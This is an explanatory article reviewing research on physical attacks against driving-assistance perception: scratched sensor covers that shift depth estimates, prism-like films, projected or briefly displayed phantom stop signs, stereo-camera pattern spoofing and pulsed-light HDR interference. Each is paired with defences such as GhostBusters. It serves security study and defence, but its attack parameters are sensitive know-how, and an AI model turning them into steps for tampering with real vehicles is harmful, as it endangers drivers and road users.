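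*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a study of patches on traffic signs, raises two objections to all films of this kind. The attacker needs direct access to the camera, which the paper describes as unrealistic, and cannot switch the film on for one chosen junction. Such access is hard to get, although a workshop or a supplier would have it. Because the film is always on, the driver has many chances to notice that the system no longer reports signs, but the car is also at risk at every junction until someone does.

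The detectors in these experiments are old. YOLOv5 dates from 2020, and there appears to be no published test of a printed lens film on the detectors of 2025 or 2026. Recent papers still cite work on these attacks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites another journal article on translucent patches against object detectors, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), which studies attacks on the camera's own optics, cites the work on both the dots and the ovals.

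## Scratches and tape on the sensor cover

Anyone who finds a printed film on a lens can tell that somebody put it there. Two studies from 2026 altered the surface in front of a sensor without printing anything on it. In one, small scratches cause errors in software that estimates how far away other vehicles are. In the other, a light-bending film redirects the view of a camera or a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Neither study is about stop signs. The printed ovals made a detector miss objects, while these attacks mostly make the system report objects in the wrong place.

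### How a scratch makes a streak

Scratches on an old windscreen are hard to see until an oncoming headlight at night makes them show up as bright lines across the glass. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a team at Clemson University used the same effect to attack a camera.

A lens focuses light from a distant point onto one point on the image sensor. A scratch on the lens or its cover scatters part of that light, mostly along one axis, so it lands along a line. In even, diffuse light, this stray light is weak and spreads across the picture. A headlight, or the sun's reflection on a car body, is so much brighter than its surroundings that its stray light forms a visible streak. The scratch itself, like a printed dot on the lens, never appears sharply in the picture.

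The camera's optics largely determine how long the streak is, but its position changes from frame to frame. In the team's model, the streak lies along the line of the scratch as the lens projects it into the picture. Its centre is the point on that line closest to the lamp, and it fades as the lamp moves away from the line:

streak brightness = full brightness × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the lamp's distance from the line and σ sets how quickly the streak fades. The streak keeps 61 per cent of its brightness at a distance of σ, 14 per cent at 2σ and 1 per cent at 3σ. The attacker chooses the line but depends on traffic for the lamp. If the lamp belongs to the car whose distance the software is estimating, the streak tends to follow that car through the picture, whereas a printed oval stays in one place.

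To add the streak to a picture, the team used a second formula, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

seen brightness = 1 − (1 − scene brightness) × (1 − streak brightness)

This expands to the formula for a pure white translucent film whose opacity is the streak's brightness. A streak of brightness 0.5 raises a dark patch of road from 0.2 to 0.6 and a pale bumper from 0.8 to 0.9, which halves the difference between them. The scratch therefore acts like a narrow white film, but only while a lamp shines on it.

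Such a streak can cause large errors in a distance estimate because a single image does not record distance. A small car nearby can look the same as a large one far away. Networks for monocular (single-camera) depth estimation therefore rely on learned cues, such as outlines, shading and the place where an object meets the road. The streak weakens some of these cues and adds an edge that belongs to no object.

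The attack uses two straight scratches, each described by an angle and an offset, so the attacker chooses only four numbers. A program tries combinations on a series of frames and keeps those that shift the estimate furthest in the desired direction. The program needs approximate data about the camera and the outputs of a model similar to the one in the car, but no access to the model's inner workings.

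### Simulated streaks on recorded drives

The largest errors occurred in simulation. The team took 892 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and added the streaks in software. They used lidar measurements from the same drives as the true distances. They attacked three depth networks and three detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around vehicles from a single image.

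The table gives the average results at night, as percentages of the true distance. A positive error means the network places the vehicle too far away. The last three columns show how much the scratches changed that error.

| Network | Error without scratches | Random scratches | Designed for "closer" | Designed for "farther" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 (depth) | −11.2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
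| md4all (depth) | +13.9 | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth (depth) | +2.9 | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |
| FCOS3D (boxes) | −0.3 | +1.3 | −1.7 | +6.5 |
| PGD (boxes) | −0.8 | +0.8 | −1.9 | +6.2 |
| OVM3D (boxes) | −7.2 | −0.4 | −7.5 | +8.5 |

The study's main finding is that scratches can make vehicles appear up to 32 per cent closer or 36 per cent farther away. These figures describe the change in a network's estimate, so the final error also depends on its estimate without scratches. Without scratches, md4all estimates that a car 30 metres away is about 34 metres away. The "closer" scratches reduce that estimate to about 24 metres, which is 18.5 per cent too close. With the "farther" scratches, DCPI-Depth estimates that a car 30 metres away is nearly 42 metres away.

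The random scratches look mild partly because the table averages shifts in both directions, which cancel out. A single random scratch may cause a larger shift than the average in its column.

The box detectors' estimates were much steadier, probably because, the team suggests, the detectors have learned the usual sizes of vehicles, which limits how much a streak can change the estimate. Scratches also made the detectors miss between 5.8 and 8.1 per cent of the vehicles they had found without scratches by day, but less than 1 per cent at night.

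The team scored all the designed scratches in the table on the same frames it had used to optimise them. A real attacker has to scratch the cover before knowing which cars will come into view. On new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles, the depth networks showed 24 to 92 per cent of the original shift. The team highlights a case that kept 90 per cent, but the average over the twelve combinations of network, time of day and direction is about 61 per cent.

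An attacker who designs the scratches on a different model from the one under attack also loses control over whether objects seem closer or farther away. When scratches designed on one depth network were tested on another at night, the largest shifts always increased DCPI-Depth's distance estimates and reduced those of the other two networks, whichever network the scratches came from. Scratches designed on a depth network barely changed the box detectors' distance estimates, but made the detectors lose between 13 and 52 per cent of their targets.

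### Real scratches in front of fixed cameras

For the physical tests, the team mounted two synchronised cameras on a tripod beside a car park. One had a clean cover and the other a scratched one, first of acrylic and then of glass. The team took the scratches from the nuScenes simulation and did not adjust them for the new site. No lidar recorded the true distance, so the team used the clean camera's estimate as the reference.

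When the target car was parked, the effect depended strongly on the angle of the light. By day, one detector's estimate shifted by up to 10.7 per cent. At night, the largest shift was 16.9 per cent, with the headlights 15 degrees off the camera's axis. When the headlights pointed straight at the camera, the detector missed the car in every frame through the scratched cover and in 6.1 per cent of frames through the clean one. With high beams, it missed the car in every frame through both covers, so strong glare can prevent detection even without scratches.

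The car then drove towards the cameras. The scratches had the most effect when it was between 15 and 30 metres away. In the strongest case, by day, md4all estimated a car's distance as roughly 26 metres from the scratched view and 20 metres from the clean view. A car needs 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a system that relied on the false estimate for a stationary car would calculate that it had 12 metres left before it must brake, when it had 6.

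The night results matter in different situations because headlights point forwards. A front camera sees headlights on oncoming cars, such as when the driver wants to turn across their path, and much less often on the car ahead in the same lane.

Two control tests support the explanation. With clean covers on both cameras, the estimates differed by at most about 1.5 per cent by day but by 3.3 and 5.7 per cent at night, so the cameras themselves may account for part of the smaller night-time shifts. With the scratched cover in place and the car's lights off, the average change at night was 0.1 per cent for md4all and 1.6 per cent for the box detector, so the scratches have little effect until a suitable light appears.

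A second camera does not necessarily help. The team also scratched the cover over one half of a stereo camera, which calculates distance from the differences between two views. Within the streak, the camera measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away. An automatic braking system that relied on this reading would brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

The cameras stood still in all these tests, and no car acted on the estimates. The team also did not test a camera behind a windscreen, where many driver-assistance cameras sit. It calculated that moving the scratch only seven millimetres farther from the lens shortens the streak by 35 per cent, so a scratch on the windscreen may well have less effect. The attack also fails when so many lamps are in view that their streaks cover the target and hide the intended pattern.

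### Software that tries to remove the streak

The team tried three kinds of defence on md4all, all in simulation. Two programs that remove lens flare worked fairly well by day and left 30 to 45 per cent of the shift. At night they reduced the "farther" shift only from 23.0 per cent to 21.5 and 19.6 per cent. One of them also erased real headlights and a nearby lamp, which is a problem for a system that has to notice oncoming cars. Both programs are also slow for a camera that delivers a picture every 33 milliseconds. On a powerful graphics processor, md4all took 14.6 milliseconds per picture alone, about 50 with one program and about 170 with the other.

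General image enhancement did little better. Four such methods reduced the "farther" shift at night from 23.0 per cent to between 15.9 and 22.6 per cent. One of them, which raises contrast, increased the "closer" shift from 32.4 to 37.8 per cent.

The third defence was adversarial training, which means training the network further on pictures with simulated attacks. The team then designed new scratches against the retrained network, and these shifted its night-time estimates by −33.5 and +20.2 per cent, about as much as before. Retraining also raised the network's ordinary error at night from 13.9 to 19.8 per cent. The test was demanding because the attacker could adapt to the retrained network. The published results do not cover the case where a carmaker sends out a retrained network after someone has scratched a camera, and the attacker cannot adjust the scratches without returning to the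 car.

### A film that turns the view

Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at VehicleSec, a vehicle security symposium, in August 2026, where it won a Best Paper award. According to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the attack uses a film that bends light by a fixed angle, much like a prism. Someone looking through a prism sees a sharp picture of things that are off to one side.

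Driving software treats each camera pixel as having a fixed direction relative to the car. The film changes that direction for every pixel it covers. The study tested shifts of 20 degrees. If the film shifted the whole view evenly by that much, an object 20 metres straight ahead would appear about 7 metres to the side, roughly two lanes away.

The film bends a lidar's laser pulse on its way out and the echo on its way back, so the measured distance stays about right but the direction is wrong. This can mislead lidar odometry, which works out the car's movement by comparing each scan with the one before. If the film turned the whole view by 20 degrees, driving ten metres straight ahead would look like a diagonal path ending 3.4 metres to one side, almost the width of a lane.

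Calipari and colleagues found that a 20-degree shift seriously disturbed lidar odometry and the camera's lane detection. Object detectors' confidence hardly changed, even though the objects were in the wrong positions. A system that monitors for falling confidence scores would therefore miss this attack, although it might detect the ovals.

The film was tested in a simulation, in controlled laboratory tests and with a research vehicle for autonomous driving, so the evidence for it is closer to real traffic than the evidence for the scratches. USENIX's summary lists drifting into the opposite lane as a potential consequence. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026), a German trade-press report on the TUM research, makes the stronger claim that an inconspicuous film on the sensors can cause serious accidents. That is plausible for a car that steers itself,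 but with a driver-assistance system, an attentive driver can still correct the steering.

The study proposes two kinds of check. One looks for physical traces that the film leaves in the sensor's signal. The other tests whether the scene is plausible, since a road should not appear to run off to the side while the car is driving straight along it. This second check has more evidence to use if the attacker covers only one sensor. If the film rotated the camera and lidar views by the same angle, the two would agree with each other but conflict with data from the steering and the wheels.

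The TUM staff page of Marco Calipari, the lead author, also lists PRISM-D, a method that detects tampered camera images by PRNU, the tiny fixed differences in sensitivity between a sensor's pixels that act as its fingerprint. Because these differences arise in the sensor, a film in front of the lens should leave them intact. The method therefore seems better suited to detecting images replaced after the camera took them.

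### What each attack needs, and who would notice

| | Scratches | Light-bending film |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the car | Once, at the camera | Once, at the camera or lidar |
| Knowledge of the model | Outputs of a similar model | None for the shift itself |
| Light source | A bright, compact lamp or reflection | No special source |
| When it acts | Only when such a light meets the scratches | All the time |
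| Most realistic test | Fixed cameras, approaching car | Research vehicle |

Both attacks require someone to reach the sensor unobserved. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) considers this a small obstacle because the sensors are accessible from outside, and asks readers when they last checked theirs for tape. Few drivers ever check, but a film that turns the view by 20 degrees affects lane detection on every road, so lane keeping would probably malfunction from the first journey. The driver might not suspect a film, but would have good reason to switch the function off and take the car to a workshop. A mechanic could find the film by looking, or by aligning the camera with a test board, which would appear far from its proper place.

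The scratches are harder to detect. They cause errors only when the light and the other car are in certain positions, and the driver normally never sees the camera's picture. A test board in an evenly lit workshop would probably not reveal them either, because the scratched cover changed the estimates little when the car's lights were off. A mechanic who noticed the scratches would take them for wear, but that does no harm if the workshop replaces scratched covers anyway. Workshops have a reason to replace them even without an attacker, because random scratches in the simulation shifted the depth networks' night-time estimates by an average of 3 to 8 per cent.

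## Images shown for a fraction of a second, and a detector for them

Films and scratches stay on the car, where a driver or mechanic may find them, but an image from a projector or screen disappears when it is switched off. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used such images, which they named phantoms, to mislead two driver-assistance systems. One was in a Tesla Model X, which can brake and steer by itself. The other, the Mobileye 630, is an add-on windscreen camera with a small display, and it only warns the driver.

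A phantom is an ordinary picture of a person or a stop sign, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network. The detector is right in a sense, because the camera's image does contain a stop sign. The team traces the weakness to training. Detectors learn from photographs of real objects, and no label in the training data marks a projected sign as one to ignore. As a result, they learn outlines, edges and colours, which a projection shares with the real thing. The same weakness appears without an attacker. In one of the team's examples, a standard detector reported the people in advertising posters as pedestrians.

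### A pedestrian projected onto the road

For the first test, the team closed a road, projected a picture of a pedestrian onto its surface and drove the Tesla towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed an obstacle ahead, and the car braked by itself to 14 mph (about 23 km/h).

That slowdown removes about 40 per cent of the car's kinetic energy, enough to surprise a driver following closely, but it is not an emergency stop. Some press accounts describe a stronger reaction. *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a Wired report reprinted by Ben-Gurion University, describes the Tesla stopping for a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. The team's own account gives the two speeds above and presents the test as an ordinary phantom attack, not a split-second one. It describes a single drive, so it shows that the reaction can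 happen but not how often.

Projected lane markings also made the car drift towards the oncoming lane, according to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* (2020), a summary of early news coverage. Vumetric adds that Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration by using an experimental stop-sign feature in some of the tests. If so, the early stop-sign results are weaker evidence about customers' cars at that time, but the objection has no obvious bearing on the pedestrian result.

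### Ten frames of a stop sign

A driver is more likely to overlook a brief image, so the team measured how long a phantom had to appear for the Tesla to detect it.

The projector showed 24 frames a second, so each lasted about 41 milliseconds. The team made 24 videos. In the first, which ran for 24 seconds, one frame in each second showed a stop sign and the other 23 were empty. The sign appeared in frame 1 of the first second, frame 2 of the next, and so on. In the second video, the sign filled two consecutive frames in each of 23 seconds, and in the last it filled all 24 frames of a single second. Varying the timing matters because the car's software processes camera images on its own schedule, so a flash that always came at the same point in each second might always be caught or always be missed.

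The success rate is the share of projected signs that the car detected. The car detected every sign shown for more than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames.

This result rests on fewer trials than the number of videos suggests. A video in which the sign lasts for ten pictures contains only 15 appearances, and the last video contains one. If the team played each video once, the 14 videos with longer signs contain 105 appearances in total. Zero failures in n independent trials are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, which here is 3/105, or just under 3 per cent. The result therefore supports "nearly always" rather than "always", though the difference matters little to an attacker.

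The screen stood directly in front of the car, so the sign was close and easy to see. A smaller sign farther away could take longer to detect. The test counted detections and did not measure whether the car braked.

The table converts the durations in this and the following experiments into the distance that a car covers at 50 km/h.

| Duration | What it stands for | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
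| 41 ms | One picture from the projector | 0.6 m |
| 100 ms | Shortest projection that worked on the Mobileye | 1.4 m |
| 125 ms | Sign in an advertisement, Mobileye | 1.7 m |
| 416 ms | Tesla detected every longer sign | 5.8 m |
| 500 ms | Sign in an advertisement, Tesla | 6.9 m |

The conference paper's abstract describes objects that appear for "a few milliseconds", but every successful attack with a published duration lasted longer. The research software described earlier starts a track after six consecutive detections, which take 0.2 seconds. The image shown to the Tesla lasted about twice as long, 416 milliseconds. The Tesla may have required more evidence, but nobody outside the company knows which rule it applied.

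### A stop sign in an advertisement

*Demo*, a short 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes how the team then hid a stop sign in a video advertisement. They added the sign to one corner of an arbitrary fast-food advertisement for 500 milliseconds and played the video on a television in the middle of a closed campus road, as a stand-in for a digital billboard. The Tesla, now with newer hardware, approached with Autopilot engaged, identified the sign and stopped in the road.

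The car must have kept braking after the sign vanished, because a car can't stop in half a second unless it is moving very slowly. This is consistent with how some production systems keep a detected sign in memory.

According to the paper, the sign filled nine consecutive frames, which would last 500 milliseconds only at 18 frames a second, an unusual rate for video. At 24 frames a second, they would last 375 milliseconds, slightly below the threshold above which the car detected every sign. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding, but it makes the exact duration uncertain.

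People can see a sign that lasts half a second, since they can recognise pictures that appear for much less time. The driver will miss the attack only if they are looking elsewhere or take the sign for part of the advertisement, and the team looked for places in the video that attract little attention. It is also easier to fool a car with a television in its path than with a billboard beside a motorway, which is higher up and at an angle. The researchers told Wired that the method would also work on a large billboard, but the published test didn't include one.

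Tesla told the researchers by email that Autopilot is for attentive drivers who keep their hands on the wheel. One of the researchers, Yisroel Mirsky, replied that people don't use it that way. An attentive driver can override a false stop by pressing the accelerator, but the driver behind still has to react to the unexpected braking.

### Which system needed 125 milliseconds

Reports of this work often mention a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds but disagree about which system it fooled. The confusion starts with Nassi and colleagues' own project page for *Phantom of the ADAS*, whose headline says that Tesla's Autopilot stopped for a 125-millisecond sign on a billboard.

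The researchers' other publications and press coverage of their work suggest that the 125-millisecond figure applies to the Mobileye. The workshop paper on the Tesla gives 500 milliseconds. The Wired report gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) for the Mobileye. Moiseev (2021), in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"*, gives similar figures from the researchers' talk at a security conference, with 400 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for the Mobileye. An early announcement from Ben-Gurion University (2020) linked the 125 milliseconds to "a driving assistance system" without naming Tesla.

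A separate measurement supports this reading. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, reports that a projected sign had to last at least 100 milliseconds to fool the Mobileye. At 24 frames a second, two frames last 83 milliseconds and three last 125. The two Mobileye figures therefore agree if the advertisement ran at that rate, since three frames would be the shortest sign that could work.

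The 125-millisecond figure therefore applies to the Mobileye. A Tesla may occasionally have detected a sign shown that briefly, since 416 milliseconds is the duration above which it missed none. But in the demonstration where the car stopped, the sign was shown for about four times as long as 125 milliseconds.

### What the Mobileye accepted

The researchers also conclude from the Mobileye experiments that the camera recognised signs by shape alone. It accepted speed limit signs in the wrong colours, including one in black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes, among them a triangle, a star and an arrow. It accepted projections at every hour of the day, though most reliably in the evening and at night, when the projected image stood out more.

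They also projected 21 unusual speed limits. The system ignored 15 of them and displayed a number for the other six, for example 60 for a sign that read 69, and 110 for one that read 190. Some kind of plausibility check, or a classifier that recognizes only certain numbers, was therefore already filtering out most of the incorrect signs, although the paper concludes from the six that the system does not ignore them.

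During a drive through a town, a drone projected an image that made the Mobileye display a speed limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. The Mobileye doesn't control the car, so the mistake becomes dangerous only if the driver believes it.

### Why the radar did not overrule the camera

The Tesla braked for the projection on the tarmac even though it also carried a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, and a projection doesn't reflect radio waves or sound the way a person does. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues say they believe this is "probably" a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car acts on an obstacle that only one sensor detects.

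They present this as a conjecture. They observed how the car behaved but had no access to the rule by which it weighs its sensors, and other explanations also fit. Radar constantly picks up bridges, parked cars and signposts, and driving software has often discounted objects that don't move. If the Tesla's software did so, the radar's failure to report a standing pedestrian would have been very weak evidence that no pedestrian was there.

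The conjecture also fits the projected pedestrian better than the stop sign. The television that showed the sign was a solid object in the middle of the road, so it could well have returned a radar echo. Radar also can't detect what a sign says, so its data can't conflict with the camera's on that point. The workshop paper still describes the stop as a case where the camera and depth sensors disagreed and the car followed the camera.

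Charlie Miller, then the lead autonomous vehicle security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that the attack would not have worked on most fully autonomous cars, because their lidar measures distances and does not register images. This argument is more convincing for a projected pedestrian than for a road sign on a billboard, where lidar detects a real panel and the car must still determine whether the sign applies to traffic. The Ben-Gurion researchers did not test fully autonomous cars.

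Ben Nassi, the lead author, pointed out in the same report that a car that ignores every object its other sensors fail to confirm will probably have some accidents. Such a car would brake less often for things that aren't there, but it would sometimes fail to brake for real objects. The team built a check that works on the camera's own picture and might ease this tradeoff.

### Four networks and a combiner

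GhostBusters checks the signs that the object detector reports. The software crops the image to the sign and its surroundings, and GhostBusters classifies the sign as real or fake. The driver-assistance system can then use the result to decide whether to act on the sign.

The researchers first compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects and listed seven differences visible in a picture: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four, with a small neural network for each.

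The context network receives the sign's surroundings, with the sign itself blanked out, and predicts whether a sign belongs there. A sign is plausible at the top of a pole but not in the middle of the road or in the sky.

*Surface.* The second network receives only the sign, in full colour. A projected sign takes on the texture of whatever it falls on, so brickwork or leaves may show through its red.

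*Light.* The third receives a brightness map, in which each pixel keeps only the largest of its red, green and blue values. A red of (200, 30, 40), for example, becomes 200. This removes most of the colour but keeps the pattern of light, which differs between real signs and phantoms because a real sign at night reflects headlights, while a phantom has its own light source.

*Depth.* The fourth receives the optical flow, a map of how far each point has moved between frames. As a car drives forward, nearby things move across the picture faster than distant ones. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car advances 46 centimetres per frame. A point 100 pixels from the centre of the expanding view moves outwards by about 4.9 pixels if 10 metres away and by about 2.4 if 20 metres away. A real sign in front of a wall therefore moves differently from the wall, while a sign projected onto the wall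 moves with it.

Each of the four networks passes the numbers from one of its inner layers to a fifth network, the combiner, which turns them into one decision. These numbers hold more detail than a yes-or-no vote would. The researchers call this arrangement a committee of experts.

They preferred several experts to a single network because a single network tends to rely on whichever clue is easiest. In the training data that would be brightness, so the network might fail on a dim phantom. On 90 per cent of the samples, at least one expert disagreed with the others, which suggests that they respond to different clues.

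### Data and results

To collect examples of real signs, the team drove through city streets at night with a dashboard camera. For phantoms, it drove past signs projected onto nine surfaces. A published sign detector cropped the signs from both sets of recordings, which gave 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing. The context network learned from another 20,658 road pictures with the middle blanked out, only some of which had contained a sign.

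The committee detected 99.4 per cent of the phantoms when its decision threshold was set so that it rejected no real signs. Under the same condition, a single network trained on the same task detected 97.6 per cent, missing four times as many phantoms.

The team also placed GhostBusters behind seven sign detectors. Without it, between 81.2 and 99.7 per cent of the phantoms fooled the detectors. The team reports that GhostBusters cut this to 0.01 per cent in one part of the paper and to an average below 1 per cent in another. The second figure fits the other results better, because a check that misses 0.6 per cent of phantoms lets through roughly that share of the attacks. Reaching 0.01 per cent would need a stricter threshold, which would also reject some real signs.

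GhostBusters needs little computing power. It has about one million parameters, against about 144 million for VGG19, a well-known image network. It took an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card that processed signs in batches of 500. A car has to check one or two signs at a time on a weaker chip, and small batches use such chips less efficiently. But even ten times the measured time would fit into the 33 milliseconds between two frames.

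The data limit how far these results generalize. All the real signs came from night drives, so the test did not measure the false-alarm rate in daytime. The phantoms in the training set were projections, but the attack that made the public see a need for GhostBusters used a screen. A screen has no bricks or leaves to show through the image, and it lights the whole advertisement in the same way. The context network might well flag a stop sign in the corner of a fast-food advertisement, but these figures don't measure that. Frames from one drive also look very similar, so if the images were split randomly, near-copies ended up in both the training and test sets, and the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a new surface.

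Other groups have since worked on the same problem. Two further phantom detectors, *PhaDe* and *DeGhost*, appeared in 2024.

### Attacks on the check itself

An attacker who knows about GhostBusters would try to design a phantom that gets past it. The team tested it against eight published white-box attack methods. On average, the committee's accuracy under attack was more than 50 per cent higher than any single expert's.

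The researchers also give physical reasons for this. An attacker with a projector controls the phantom's colours but not how the wall behind it moves across the camera's picture, so the depth network is hard to influence. A smooth wall hides the texture but is often an implausible context for a sign. Headlights and daylight both wash out the projection.

These arguments are strongest for a phantom of a person or a car, which should have depth but is flat. Real road signs are also flat, so the depth network provides less evidence about signs and the detector must rely more on the other networks, as the team acknowledges. The comparison also covers each expert only alone and as a member of the committee. An attack on all four networks and the combiner at once would be a harder test, and the committee's margin over single experts doesn't predict how well it would resist one.

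An attacker could also abuse such a check by making a real sign look false. If someone lights up a genuine stop sign until it resembles a projection, the check may discard it, and the driver-assistance system would then miss the sign. The team's attacks made false signs look real, so how easily the reverse works is an open question.

### How rare a false alarm has to be

A false alarm occurs when GhostBusters mistakes a real sign for a phantom. The absence of false alarms was partly the team's choice, because it tuned the threshold until none remained. At that threshold, GhostBusters still detected 99.4 per cent of phantoms.

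A rate of zero in the test also does not mean the rate on the road is zero. By the rule of thumb from the duration test, the true rate could be as high as 3/5,108, or about 0.06 per cent, even if all 5,108 test images had been genuine signs. Many were phantoms, and if half were genuine, the limit doubles to about 0.12 per cent. The limit is higher still because the images came from a limited number of drives and were not really independent.

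At a rate of 0.06 per cent, the detector would discard about one real sign in 1,700, or roughly one every eight days for a car that passes 200 signs a day. Most of these errors would hardly matter, but discarding a stop sign could be dangerous.

Whether a carmaker should accept this trade-off depends on how common phantoms are. In 2020 the researchers said that nobody had yet found such an attack outside an experiment. If one sign in a million is a phantom, a false-alarm rate of 0.06 per cent means the detector rejects 600 real signs for every phantom it catches. The carmaker could reduce the harm from false alarms by warning the driver about a suspicious sign instead of ignoring it, but it would first need to measure the false-alarm rate on hundreds of thousands of genuine signs, by day and in rain.

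### Signs that never reach the check

GhostBusters examines only what the detector has already found and cropped, so it can remove a sign from the detector's output but can't add one that was hidden from the detector.

The ovals on the webcam's lens made the detector miss 42 per cent of the stop signs it had otherwise found. GhostBusters would receive crops of only the remaining 58 per cent, so the system could act on at most that share, and on less if GhostBusters wrongly rejected any real signs. A defence that filters a detector's reports cannot recover signs the detector missed, however accurate the defence is.

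GhostBusters doesn't help against altering attacks either. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a real sign on a real pole in a plausible place, so the check correctly passes it. GhostBusters therefore defends only against creating attacks, and among those only against the ones that use flat images.

### Half a second of false distance

Two studies from September 2026 use brief light without showing the camera a false object. In one, the camera misjudges the distance to a real object.

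The target is a stereo camera, like the one in the scratch experiments. It calculates distance from disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the camera's two pictures. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that distance varies inversely with disparity, and that repeating patterns are a known difficulty because a point in the first picture matches several places in the second equally well.

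A picket fence can make a stereo camera misjudge distance. Suppose that for a certain camera the distance in metres is 200 divided by the disparity in pixels. A fence 20 metres away then has a disparity of 10 pixels. If its posts appear 5 pixels apart, the software can easily match a post in one image with its neighbour in the other. Depending on the direction of the mismatch, the disparity becomes 15 pixels, which puts the fence at about 13 metres, or 5 pixels, which puts it at 40. The error is much larger when the fence seems farther away than it is.

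Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, turned this weakness into an attack. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras are calibrated and sample the scene in pixels, and report that simple repeating patterns let an attacker finely control the estimated distance. On one commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. According to the University of Florida's press release on the study, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a chessboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception software placed part of that vehicle too close.

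In the team's driving test, half a second of this attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used software framework for automated driving. In a simulator, the attack also worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h, at which a car covers 5.6 metres in half a second. The result shows that a system may need no more time to accept a false distance than the Tesla needed to accept a false stop sign. A car on sale might not brake, however, because the framework is not a production car's software.

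GhostBusters would not help here, because the vehicle in front is real. The team found the same vulnerability across the systems it tested, which included two classical matching methods, three neural networks, two commercial cameras and a model that combines stereo with lidar. Miller's confidence in lidar is therefore less justified as a general rule. A lidar measures the distance correctly, but a system that combines its measurements with a false stereo estimate can still get the distance wrong.

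Existing defences failed. The team's own defence uses similarity scores to detect when two pictures match almost equally well at several disparities. The software can then suppress the doubtful estimate instead of picking one candidate. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models to respond differently to patterns that create this ambiguity. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker, which gives manufacturers a reason to fix it regardless of the risk of attack.

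### Light pulses between exposures

In the second study, *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulsed light to interfere with cameras while they were still capturing a single picture. The cameras use high dynamic range (HDR), a technique for scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. An HDR camera takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones preserve it in the shadows.

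Merging exposures works only if the light stays the same throughout. In one sensor that the paper cites, the exposures last about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a grey patch of road delivers 10 units of light per millisecond, the short exposure collects 8 units and the long one 500, and dividing by the exposure time gives 10 for both. If a pulsing lamp then lights the patch, the short exposure may fall between two pulses and still give 10, while the long one catches several pulses, collects 1,500 units and gives 30. The camera's software then has to combine these two different values into one picture.

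The resulting image depends on the camera's software, which manufacturers keep secret, so the attack's effects differed considerably between the cameras the team tested. A smartphone produced extremely dark frames, at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light of the same strength, half of the time. A home security camera did so 33.7 per cent of the time. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures instead.

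The comparison with steady light is the strongest part of the study because it separates the effect of the pulses from that of a bright lamp. The pulses made the security camera switch on its own lighting for poor visibility in all ten trials. Neither steady light nor flashes at random intervals ever did.

Merging exposures may not explain all of the darkening. One camera in the test did not use HDR, yet 27 per cent of its frames were at least 50 per cent darker than under steady light, though only 1 per cent were extremely dark. Pulsed light evidently disturbs ordinary exposure control too, and the evidence that HDR is especially vulnerable comes mainly from the extremely dark frames.

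The team tested the pulses on a vehicle with an add-on driver-assistance device that runs openpilot, an open-source program. The car was parked, and the lamp was close to the camera and straight ahead of it. When an object was in front of the car, the display normally showed a blocked path in red, but under the pulses it showed no path. In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50 per cent darker in 23 per cent of frames. A speed limit sign became brighter and glare spread around it, but its contrast with the background did not fall in any frame.

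The vehicle test showed only that the path was missing from the display, and Domeke and colleagues state that this does not establish a failure of detection, planning or vehicle control. The test also compared the pulses only with a lamp that was switched off, so it can't show that the pulsing mattered. A steady bright light that close might have removed the path as well. In the simulation, the effect by day stayed below about 8 per cent even in the most favourable positions, so the attack seems to be a problem mainly at night.

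Each pulse is far shorter than a phantom, but the lamp has to keep pulsing throughout the attack. People nearby can see the bright light aimed at the car.

The proposed defence compares the exposures before the camera merges them. If one is much brighter than expected from recent images, the software leaves it out and merges the rest. In simulated night scenes, the defence found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The typical error in the picture's brightness fell from 60 to 13 per cent.

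Because this step comes before the object detector, it could in principle restore an object that the detector would otherwise miss, which GhostBusters cannot do. The test was easy, though, because the team always corrupted the long exposure and no other, and a real attacker might not. Real roads also have sudden changes of light from tunnel exits, oncoming headlights and LED lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice, and the software would have to distinguish these from an attack. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the interval between frames, but it was written for a laboratory computer, and a version built into the camera could be much faster.

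## Retroreflective patches that act only in headlights

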